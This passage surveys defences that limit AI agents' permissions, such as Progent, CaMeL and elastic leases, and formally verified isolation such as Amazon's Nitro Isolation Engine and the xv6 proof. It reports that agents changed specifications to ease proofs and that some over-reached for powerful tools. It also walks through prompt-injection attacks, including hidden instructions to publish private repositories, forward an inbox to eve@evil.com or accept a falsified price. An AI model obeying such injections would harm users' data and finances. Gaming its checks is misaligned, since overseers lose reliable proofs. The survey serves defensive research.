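A separate account limits an agent to its job, but the account has to cover every task in that job, so during any one task it holds permissions that the task doesn't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* gives the example of a coding assistant that uses one of GitHub's older, broad access tokens. With this token, the assistant has roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on any repository open to the user. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools for that repository.

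The surplus privileges are dangerous because strangers can write issues in public repositories. In one reported attack, an instruction hidden in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent was a confused deputy. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection in general as a variant of this problem, and Iyer and Babu (2026) call agents "confused deputies by construction" in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*.

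A token that could only read the one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that might involve another repository. The agent's permissions therefore have to change between tasks, and sometimes in the middle of one.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and can set conditions on the details of the call, such as who receives a message. As in Cedar, forbid rules override allow rules, and calls are denied by default. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, then proposes changes as the agent learns more.

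In the main example, a user asks an agent to do what an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week" says. Another email in the inbox contains a prompt injection.

| What the agent does | What happens | Change to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Finds Alice's email | The email asks for a summary of recent emails, posted on the chat service Slack | Add reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages (needs approval) |
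| Looks up the Slack details | The user's Slack name turns out to be "alice" | Allow Slack messages only to "alice" (automatic) |
| Reads 20 recent emails | One says to forward the inbox to eve@evil.com | The model may propose adding permission to send email (needs approval, which the approver can refuse) |
| Tries to email the inbox to Eve | Progent blocks the call, because no rule allows sending email | None |
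| Posts the summary to "alice" | Progent allows the call | None |

The model that proposes changes may itself have read the injection, so Progent doesn't rely on its judgement. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. Progent adopts a new policy P′ automatically only if

> A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver checks whether a change only narrows the set of allowed calls, much as Zelkova compares two AWS policies. Every other change needs approval from a person or from settings that a person chose earlier. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, whatever the model has read.

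Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, chat and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so most of the protection must have come from the policies and not from the approval step. The first policy alone, with no later changes, cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

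Most of these tests used GPT-4o, an old model. Only 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without any defence, and Progent reduced this to 0.5%.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent is only as good as its policies, and that hostile text in a tool's output might cause an update that relaxes them. The solver turns any such relaxation into a request for approval, so the approver has the difficult job of spotting the malicious ones. In the example, both the legitimate expansion and the malicious one originated in an email. If Eve had forged a to-do list from Alice, the resulting request would have looked just like the legitimate one.

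Iyer and Babu's own system hides dangerous tools until the agent needs them and a trusted source has authorised their use. For example, the tool for sending email stays hidden until a separate step has confirmed the recipient. On their benchmark, this eliminated high-risk calls caused by injected text, and tests with seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. But the defence failed when the injected text could forge the confirmation.

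### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, prevents the model that plans a task from reading untrusted text at all. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

1. A "privileged" model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message to that address.
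2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the chat messages.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the tags against the policies and allows or denies the call.

If one of the chat messages says to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the quarantined model can't delete anything and the program contains no such step. But a message could also say that Bob's new address is eve@evil.com. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyzes this design and notes that hostile content can make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

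The tags are meant to catch this. A policy can forbid sending messages to any address that came from an untrusted source. This keeps the message from reaching Eve, but it also blocks messages to the real Bob, whose address came from the same channel, so the user has to supply or approve the address.

Tags can also miss an attacker's influence. For example, a program might send a contract to the legal department if a supplier's letter mentions a dispute, and to the sales department otherwise. The user supplied both addresses, so neither has an untrusted tag, yet the supplier decides who gets the contract. For this reason, Rajani and colleagues tracked what had influenced each value. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap by also tagging whatever depends on such a choice.

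*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that this design can't handle tasks whose steps are written in untrusted data. For example, it can't carry out a useful request like "Do what Alice's email says", because the privileged model would have to plan steps that it isn't allowed to read. Progent can handle such tasks, but requires approval.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, which can waste a lot of work. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL detects this only at the last step, after a long analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, translates the whole program into a diagram of its possible states before it runs. A model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams, then looks for any path that cuts off a computer without approval.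 If it finds one, the privileged model receives a description of the path and can repair the plan. The diagram lets every loop repeat any number of times, so CaMeLoT can reject some safe plans.

### Predicting permissions from the request

A simpler method is to read the request before the agent starts and choose from a fixed list of permissions. Halil Noyan tested this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. The test used 600 synthetic requests from a fictional company with six departments, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of 31. A small language model learned from 500 of the requests and predicted the permissions for the other 100:

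| What the agent receives | Average exposure left | Exposure removed | Tasks that lost a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Whatever its department may use | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Whatever the model predicts | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only what both allow | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

Limits by role removed little of the exposure because a department does many kinds of work. Limits by task removed most of it, but the third column can mislead without the fourth, because removing a permission lowers the exposure even if the task needs that permission. An agent with no permissions would score 100%. In the last row, the extra 0.2 percentage points came entirely from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

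Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using the system in a real company. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that tasks need, had to be at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. The strictest setting reached a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks lost a needed permission. Claude Haiku 4.5, which received six examples instead of training, lowered that share to 10% at best, with a precision of 0.697. If a company's agents handled 1,000 tasks a day and 23% lost a needed permission, 230 tasks would fail or wait for someone to help.

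Noyan doubts that a better model would improve the results much, because some permissions are too coarse. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the remaining weighted surplus. It covers both harmless and sensitive records, so even a perfect model would have to grant access to both. Using a fixed list to decide which agents could email outsiders helped more than any change of settings. It cut the share of tasks that lost a needed permission from 21% to 18% and raised precision.

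Real requests are often vaguer than synthetic ones, so the error rate in practice could well be higher. If an attacker can alter the request, the model will grant whatever privileges the altered request seems to need.

### Permissions that expire

An agent can also keep a permission after the part of the task that needed it is over. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, presents Portico, a system that withdraws permissions during a task. In the main example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and then pass it on to a second:

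1. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test.
2. It requests the second file. A contract written beforehand allows this, so Portico grants temporary access.
3. The agent edits the second file and the tests pass.
4. Portico withdraws access to the second file and removes it from the agent's list of options.

Portico changes an agent's permissions in response to events it can observe, such as a passed test, and ignores the agent's claims about what it needs. In a controlled comparison, it rejected all ten attempts to reuse an expired permission. A version that granted the same permissions but never withdrew them allowed all ten. This confirms that the mechanism works as designed, but it doesn't measure how often agents would reuse old permissions in ordinary work. An agent also keeps any information it read from a file before losing access.

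### Elastic least privilege

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes that an agent start with a small set of permissions and lease more temporarily, within limits its owner has set. Each lease draws by the minute on a budget that refills over time. In the suggested scheme, read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3 and admin permission 9. Permissions with higher weights expire sooner, so a read lease lasts at most 60 minutes and a write lease at most 20.

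The price rises as the agent approaches a dangerous combination of three properties: it reads untrusted input, it has access to sensitive data, and it can change things or send information outside. With all three, a stranger's text could make the agent steal data. If φ is the fraction of these properties that the agent has had since its session began, the multiplier on its costs is 1/(1 − φ):

- **One property:** φ = 1/3, so the multiplier is 1/(2/3) = 1.5.
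- **Two properties:** φ = 2/3, so the multiplier is 1/(1/3) = 3.
- **Three properties:** φ = 1, which would make the price infinite. The system refuses the request, however large the budget.

The multiplier applies to everything the agent is leasing. Take the coding assistant, which already reads issues written by strangers and so has one property. Leasing read access to a public repository's code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access gives the assistant a second property, because anyone can see what it writes there. The total then rises to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. Leasing both for 20 minutes would cost 240 units. An assistant that spends six minutes reading to find the fault, and only then leases write access for six minutes, pays 93. (Its second stage costs 14 units a minute instead of 12, because repeated requests raise the price.)

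Giving up a permission lowers the cost, but the properties remain until the session ends. An agent that has read private code keeps the text in its memory, so it isn't allowed to publish anything even after its access to the code expires.

The proposal includes a simulated attack in which a hidden instruction tells the agent to collect private repositories and publish them. The agent leases eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The system twice blocks it from publishing, and the owner receives a single request for 22 private repositories when the agent should be summarizing issues. The ban on the third property prevents the theft. The budget alone would not, because it only limits how much data an agent can reach and for how long, and a secret can leak in seconds.

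The simulation illustrates the idea with convenient numbers and does not test a working system. The ban depends on someone labelling every tool correctly and on the agent having no other route to the data. It also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner makes an exception.

### Testing limits on combinations

Noyan tested a cruder version of this idea, using rules that forbade certain pairs of permissions. One rule removed an agent's permission to make web requests if it could also read the database, except in the department whose work required both. When the prediction model was working, the rules never applied, because the model had already avoided every forbidden pair. When Noyan bypassed the model, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, but also blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks there. They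 made no difference in the other three departments.

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 never needed both permissions in the pair. They lost one only because their department was allowed both. Blocking the second permission only after the agent had used the first would avoid almost all of these failures. Noyan recommends this but did not test it. The elastic model also works this way, since it tracks what a session has actually held.

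Agents can also be dangerous in combination, for example when one that reads contracts passes their text to one that can send email. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes mapping a company's agents to find such cases. The map has an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second can read, or if the two can exchange messages, provided the potential impact exceeds a threshold the company sets. The analysis then treats each agent as if it also had the permissions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. This identifies pairs that deserve a closer look, but many of them may never pass on anything harmful.

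### Choosing among permitted tools

An agent still chooses which tools to use within its limits. Yang and colleagues tested eleven models on ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 tasks that could all be done with a less powerful tool. The worst model, Qwen3-8B, chose a more powerful one too early in 64.9% of the tasks.

Tool failures account for much of this. Parkinson and colleagues ran the same tasks in October 2026 and found that Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in only 8.1% of them when every tool worked. When each modest tool failed on the first try, the model turned to a powerful tool too early in 56.6% of the tasks.

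Ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests, did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave two small models this training, the rate at which they chose powerful tools early fell from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model but rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This isn't surprising, because the requests in the test were harmless and only the choice of tool was wrong. Instructing models to prefer modest tools helped, though less after several failures. Training that rewarded a model for trying modest tools first worked better. It reduced Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0% and barely changed its scores on general tests.

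Parkinson and colleagues tried the cheaper remedy of telling agents how powerful each tool is. They labelled every tool as read, write or administer, with a cost from 1 to 10, and tested eight models. The largest improvement was in Qwen3.5-397B, whose rate of early powerful choices fell from 38.4% to 19.1%. Irrelevant labels about response times did not lower the rate in any model. But the privilege labels often only delayed the powerful choice, as one task about publishing an article shows:

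| What Qwen3.5-397B was given | What it did |
|---|---|
| No extra information | Tried one modest tool, which failed, then used a powerful one |
| Privilege labels | Tried all three modest tools, which each failed once, then used the same powerful one |
| Labels and an instruction to prefer low privilege | Tried one modest tool, which failed, then tried it again successfully |

ToolPrivBench counts only the first row as a mistake, although in the second row any of the modest tools would have worked on another try. Across all 544 tasks, labels alone raised the share this model finished without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 21.5%. It reached the 51.1% mentioned earlier only when it also had the instruction.

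A cautious model can also leave tasks unfinished. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never chose a powerful tool too early, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each less powerful tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction, which recommends retrying, raised its completion rate to 32.0%. Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate fell from 82.0% to 45.2% when it was given the labels, because it called nonexistent tools more often.

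Several of the tested models have successors, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 for Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7 for Qwen3.5, so current models may behave differently.

### Approval fatigue, false refusals and standing access

When an agent's permissions are narrow, somebody has to decide whether to extend them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the careless clicking that NIST warned about "approval fatigue". *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a 93% approval rate for these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts it at 97%.

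Most of the approved commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. In a test with dangerous commands, testers caught only 143 out of 1,053, according to a blog post by Hyrax. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier caught 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse over time. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for its individual and team plans.

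On these figures, the classifier reviews commands much better than a tired person does. It still missed 116 dangerous ones, so narrow permissions remain useful as a second barrier.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. This supports NIST's suggestion that users could approve a plan for the whole task in advance. Systems can also ask for approval less often. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's policy updates needed it. The elastic model combines requests. Its designers want the explanation shown to the owner to come from the system's own records, because a hijacked agent could write a persuasive excuse.

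Standing access is so common because it avoids both permission prompts and false refusals. The coding assistant with the broad token never has to wait for approval, but until the token expires, a single hidden instruction can expose every private repository.

The better choice depends on the permission. Wrongly removing an agent's access to a public manual wastes a few minutes, and letting it keep that access risks little. For payments, deletions and emails to outsiders, a delay usually does less harm than a mistake. Noyan's system accordingly requires more confidence before it grants a riskier permission. Even so, few companies would accept failures in 23% of tasks. They could begin with the system's observe-only mode, which records the actions it would have refused but still allows them, and then enforce the limits first on the riskiest permissions.

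### Harm within the task's own permissions

Limiting an agent's permissions can't stop it from misusing access that the task needs. Shi and colleagues say Progent can't prevent such attacks, and give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into favouring the seller's product over other valid options. The agent has to be able to choose a product, so there is no surplus permission to remove. Progent also doesn't cover attacks that only change what the agent writes in its answer. Iyer and Babu similarly warn that their own system can't prevent the misuse of a tool after a legitimate authorisation, or wrong details in an authorised call.

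Suppose Priya asks the document assistant to read a supplier's letter, check it against the contract and draft a reply confirming the price. A hidden line in the letter says the discount in the contract has ended. The assistant reads the letter, opens the contract and drafts a reply that accepts the higher price. Progent would allow all these calls. CaMeL would keep the supplier from adding steps to the plan, but the wrong price could still end up in the draft. Temporary permissions wouldn't help either, because the assistant still needs them when it drafts the reply.

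The same can happen without an attacker. An agent that has to delete outdated drafts can delete a current one by mistake.

Other safeguards have to deal with these cases. Ordinary software could compare the price in the draft with the price in the contract, and backups could restore a deleted draft. The company could also let the assistant save replies but not send them. The wrong price then couldn't reach the supplier until Priya sent the reply, but she would still have to notice the error.

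## 2025 to 2026: verified isolation in production and proofs written by AI

Narrow permissions help only if code can't get around them, so AI companies run the programs that models write behind isolation boundaries. There are several kinds:

| Boundary | How it works | What neighbours share | What researchers have proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The kernel gives each running program its own memory | The whole kernel | Isolation for small kernels such as seL4, but not for Linux |
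| Container | The kernel gives a group of processes its own view of files and networks | The whole kernel | Apparently nothing for the systems in wide use |
| User-space kernel | An ordinary program handles most of the requests a container would send to the real kernel | The real kernel, through a shorter list of requests | Apparently nothing for the systems in wide use |
| Small virtual machine | A hypervisor runs a separate kernel with only a few virtual devices | The hypervisor and the hardware | Isolation for SeKVM and for the core calls of Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine |
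| Enclave | Hardware or a hypervisor protects memory even from the operating system that started the enclave | The processor, and sometimes the hypervisor | Isolation for Komodo's monitor |
| WebAssembly | A program in a restricted format can use only its own memory and the functions its host provides | The host process and the kernel beneath it | That the format's type rules are sound, but not that every compiler for it is correct |

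Hostile code in a container can make hundreds of different requests to the Linux kernel, and a flaw in how the kernel handles any of them may let the code escape. In a small virtual machine, code that takes over its own kernel must still get past the hypervisor to escape. Amazon uses software called Firecracker to run customers' short programs in such virtual machines. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, lists Firecracker beside a verified product and credits it with the same "security-first approach", but does not claim that anyone has proved its isolation.

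The term "enclave" covers different things. Komodo's enclaves are protected memory on one processor, while Amazon's are separate virtual machines with no storage or outside network. Amazon's can communicate only with the virtual machine that created them, according to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* Customers still have to trust the hypervisor, according to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), so an Amazon enclave's isolation depends on the hypervisor.

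### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon's Nitro Hypervisor has kept customers' virtual machines apart since 2017. It also contains device drivers and business logic, and its designers did not plan for verification. AWS moved the part that enforces isolation into a small new program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, instead of trying to verify the whole hypervisor. Mulligan (2025) announced the program to other researchers that December in *Nitro Isolation Engine*. It became available to customers in June 2026 on machines with Amazon's Graviton5 processor, which InfoQ (2026) describes as the first in a major public cloud with formally verified hypervisor isolation.

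The design resembles SeKVM, which Li, Li and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*. They built SeKVM by splitting up existing software, whereas AWS wrote its engine from scratch to be verified.

The engine runs beneath the hypervisor. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when each one runs, but no longer has the privilege to access customers' data. It must call the engine for any operation that touches that data, and the engine checks the request first. This design is Rushby's separation kernel, and it applies least privilege to a hypervisor.

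The engine's most important job is to control a set of memory translation tables. The operating system in a virtual machine has its own table, which translates the addresses that programs use into what it takes to be physical addresses. The processor then translates these a second time, using a "stage two" table that the virtual machine can't change:

| Virtual machine | Page it asks for | Page of real memory it gets |
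|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1000 |
| B | 7 | 2000 |

Both machines can use page 7 without affecting each other. A can't reach real page 2000, because no entry in its table maps to it. But anyone who can write to A's table could add an entry for page 2000, which would let A read B's memory.

Suppose a bug makes the hypervisor request exactly that entry. In simplified form, the engine handles the request as follows:

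1. The hypervisor names the virtual machine, the page it will ask for and the page of real memory.
2. The engine checks whether the real page is free. Page 2000 belongs to B, so the engine refuses.
3. If the page is free, the engine erases whatever the last customer left there.
4. The engine adds the entry to the table.

The hypervisor's bug might stop A from working, but it doesn't expose B's data.

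### Proving that the engine is correct

AWS wrote the engine in μRust ("micro Rust"), a subset of Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects many programs with memory errors. μRust leaves out features that complicate proofs, such as dynamic dispatch, where a program chooses at run time which version of a function to call. The team defined the meaning of μRust programs in Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant that the seL4 team used.

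Every function has a contract, which states that if the precondition P is true when the function starts, the function will finish and the postcondition Q will then be true. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that tries to turn itself on. It must already be on to make the request, so the contract requires the engine to return the error "AlreadyOn" and leave everything else unchanged. The formal version is long because it also has to record all the checks the engine made earlier.

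To prove a contract, the team works backwards through the code. For each step, they calculate the weakest precondition, meaning the least that must be true beforehand for the step to go right. For example, if the result of x + y is stored in one byte, which holds values up to 255, the weakest precondition is x + y ≤ 255. If the contract guarantees that x and y are each at most 100, their sum is at most 200, so the addition is safe. If it guarantees only that each is at most 200, the proof fails, and someone has to add a check to the code or strengthen the contract.

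The contracts would be unmanageable if each had to list all the memory that a function leaves alone. Separation logic avoids this. In this logic, P ∗ R means that P is true of one part of memory and R of another part that doesn't overlap it. Writing {P} c {Q} for the contract of a piece of code c, the central rule is:

> if {P} c {Q}, then {P ∗ R} c {Q ∗ R}

For example, suppose c adds an entry to A's table and P describes only that table. Any statement R that was true of B's table is still true after c runs, and needs no separate proof.

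These contracts also guarantee that the code finishes and has no memory or runtime errors. They don't guarantee isolation, because code can follow a specification that allows leaks. The team therefore wrote a simpler description of the engine, in which each call is a single step. They linked it to the contracts by refinement and proved that it preserves confidentiality and integrity.

The confidentiality proof uses the two-state comparison familiar from noninterference. Amazon Science illustrates it with two machines, each with a private register and a public one. With numbers filled in, the program "if the private register is 1, set the public register to 1" does this:

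| | Private register | Public register before | Public register after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second machine | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An observer who sees only public registers can't distinguish the machines before the program runs, but can afterwards, and so learns the private value. The team proved that no verified step of the engine leaks a customer virtual machine's private state in this way, except through disclosures that the specification permits. Some disclosures are unavoidable, since the hypervisor has to know, for instance, when a virtual machine asks for a second processor. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other unchanged.

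Several of Graviton5's 192 cores may call the engine at once. The team proved the engine's locks correct with two further tools, Iris and Verus.

The Isabelle models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 in 2026. Much of this describes the processor, the code and the security properties, so the line counts are a poor measure of how much code the team verified. According to *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article about the proof assistant, an ordinary laptop could check a quarter of a million lines of Isabelle in half an hour.

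### What the engine's proof covers

In December 2025 Mulligan wrote that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations", including creating virtual machines, mapping memory and handling aborts. An abort occurs when a memory access fails, for example because no table entry exists. Chong, Dockins and colleagues repeated the phrase in the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, but then listed what the proofs covered so far: the core calls for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility calls and some of the abort handling. Proofs for managing PCI devices and for the virtual interrupt controller were still to come. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi also limits the coverage to calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine.

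The proof grew by 70,000 lines between these accounts, so its coverage probably didn't shrink. "All operations" may have meant all the operations that AWS had specified by then. The 2026 descriptions are the ones to rely on, and the gaps they describe are important. PCI devices include network cards, storage and GPUs. Many of them can write directly to memory, so a mistake in managing them could undo the isolation that the translation tables provide.

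The proof also assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct, as Saidi notes. The seL4 team checks its compiler's output, and C programmers can use CompCert, an optimising compiler that *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* counts among the first big successes of verification, but the engine has to rely on Rust's ordinary compiler. In December 2026, Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reported that AI code review had found new bugs in that compiler. The review had also found a flaw in Caliptra, which checks a chip's firmware, that could let unverified firmware run. Nothing connects these flaws to Amazon's engine, but isolation proofs assume that components of both kinds are correct. For timing leaks, AWS relies on giving most virtual machines their own cores and memory, as its *The EC2 approach to preventing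 side-channels* explains.

Outsiders can't yet check most of this. AWS has published its general tools for reasoning about μRust and said at the launch that it planned to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. An independent review that AWS often cites dates from 2023, before the engine existed.

Wilson presents Amazon's isolation technology as a way to run language models without exposing prompts or weights to Amazon staff. But the proof covers Graviton5, a general-purpose processor, and not the GPUs that an inference server for a large model would probably need. The document assistant's tool runner could run on Graviton5 and benefit from the proof.

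### The xv6 kernel

In September 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released a proof for xv6, a small Unix kernel used for teaching that has a file system, device drivers and support for several processor cores. AI agents wrote the proof under their direction. It verifies all 6,657 lines of the kernel and a few programs that run on it (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026).

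Their main theorem describes what a user can see. If someone types "echo hello world", the computer may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as running out of memory. This depends on almost everything in the kernel, because the wrong text could appear if the kernel mixed up two programs' memory or mishandled an interrupt. The theorem also covers power failures, so a file the user saved before a restart must still have the right contents afterwards.

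The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled program, running on the official description of a RISC-V processor, so it includes the start-up code and doesn't assume that the compiler is correct. It still assumes that the descriptions of the processor, memory and devices are accurate.

The theorem guarantees that no program can corrupt the kernel, but two of its limits matter for isolation. It is a safety property, so it rules out wrong outputs but doesn't guarantee any output. Kaashoek and Zeldovich also did not prove noninterference, so one program might still be able to learn another's secrets.

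The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel, one of which directly weakened the separation between programs. A RISC-V processor may keep old copies of instructions in a cache, and xv6 didn't clear them when it loaded a new program into memory that another had used. The processor could then have executed leftover instructions from the earlier program. Another bug was in the official processor description, where one core could accidentally restore a memory mapping that another core had just removed. The researchers noticed this bug when they couldn't complete a proof about the tables that store these mappings.

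### Labour and cost

The xv6 proof took far less human work than seL4's:

| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, in compiled form |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 1.6 million, of which agents wrote 1.27 million |
| Human work | About 20 person-years | Two people for 102 days |
| Updating the proof after a change | Between a few days and a person-year | Typically 35 minutes of agent time, and 12.2 hours at most |
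| Confidentiality | Proved in 2013 | Not proved |

(Some articles give lower figures for xv6. *SaltBench* (2026), for example, quotes 93 days and 1.18 million lines, from an earlier version of the paper.)

The two researchers spent at most 204 working days between them, less than a normal person-year. The comparison with seL4 somewhat overstates AI's advantage. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could use a processor description and a logic for concurrent programs that did not exist in 2009, and proving confidentiality for seL4 took more than three further person-years. But xv6 does more than seL4, and its proof covers several cores.

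The researchers paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of some cloud machines. This excludes their own time, which was surely worth much more. Subscriptions also cost less than paying for the same use by the token. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, at $5 per million input tokens. At that price, the 2.5 billion uncached input tokens would have cost $12,500. Costs can also be hard to predict. On one of the benchmark's tasks, Opus 4.5 used more than $500 and then stopped without solving it.

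Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed 6,058 prompts. Half had 13 words or fewer, such as a request to finish the proof of one function. The longer ones dealt with design, which the agents did less reliably. Early in the project, agents sometimes changed what a function was supposed to do to make the proof easier. The researchers then put specifications and proofs in separate files, which made it clearer to the agents what to leave alone.

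The researchers found a more serious problem near the end, when they asked an agent to confirm that every part of the project was finished and it replied that one was not. The proof checker had accepted the theorem about surviving a crash because its proof was valid, but the theorem assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it proved nothing about files that a user had saved. An agent had noted this in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full.

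Someone therefore has to read the theorem, even if nobody reads the proof. For the main xv6 theorem, this means reading 4,627 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines of processor description, which is under 2% of the whole.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used AI in October 2026 to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries that many companies already use. These libraries contain code that other programs use for tasks such as reading images or unpacking files. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines, or almost 1.5 million per library.

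The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points meet them. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the new version.

A typical guarantee is that a test program built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. If the limit is 1,000 bytes, the proof covers all of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible inputs of exactly that length, which is far too many to test. It doesn't cover inputs of 1,001 bytes. One of the bugs Claude found, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input, so a proof with a 1 MB limit would have been valid while that bug was still there.

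The guarantee also covers only crashes, so a decoder that turned every picture into a blank square would satisfy it. The proofs apply to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, in a simplified model of Linux, while most servers use other processors and run many tasks at once.

### How far verification will spread

Verification used to be rare because it was so expensive, so falling costs are a reason for optimism. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) points out that a checker rejects any incorrect proof, so a model's mistakes waste time but don't produce false theorems. Costs have fallen in projects other than xv6 too. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the messaging app Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500, when similar work had previously taken three people five months. The models have also become more independent.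 In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an expert found an early version of Claude Code surprisingly good at individual proof steps but had to manage the project himself.

Many of the optimists sell verification. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, also runs the startup &Truth, which has raised $70 million. He told the New York Times that AI makes it possible to verify software in a way that wasn't possible before. The optimists' critics mostly accept that proofs are getting easier to produce but argue that other obstacles remain.

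**Specifications.** Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to specify how software should behave before an AI system can prove that it does. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proofs and now run a verification company, warn that letting AI write the specifications too can create a false sense of security. The crash theorem for xv6 is a good example of this risk.

Experiments also suggest that specifications help models considerably. Anthropic asked a model to find 21 known bugs by trying to prove informally that the code was correct. It found eight from the code alone and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 used about a quarter fewer input tokens per solved problem when it had a specification.

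Theorem disagrees that people have to write specifications case by case. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from one proof language to another and proved 97% of the translations correct, using software-generated specifications. But translation has an obvious standard of correctness, because the result must mean the same as the original. The fuzz tests gave Claude a similar starting point for the 123 libraries. For isolation, noninterference provides a ready-made template, but someone still has to decide which disclosures to permit.

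**Hardware and other unproved layers.** Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, objects that a proof can't prevent hardware failures or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on verification, and its tests then found more faults in the verified code. He also has a product to sell, but others have had the same experience. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that random testing of a verified file-unpacking program revealed a memory error in the software that Lean programs need to run. AI can help by searching the unproved layers for bugs, as Anthropic did with the Rust compiler, though this gives much weaker assurance than proving that there are none.

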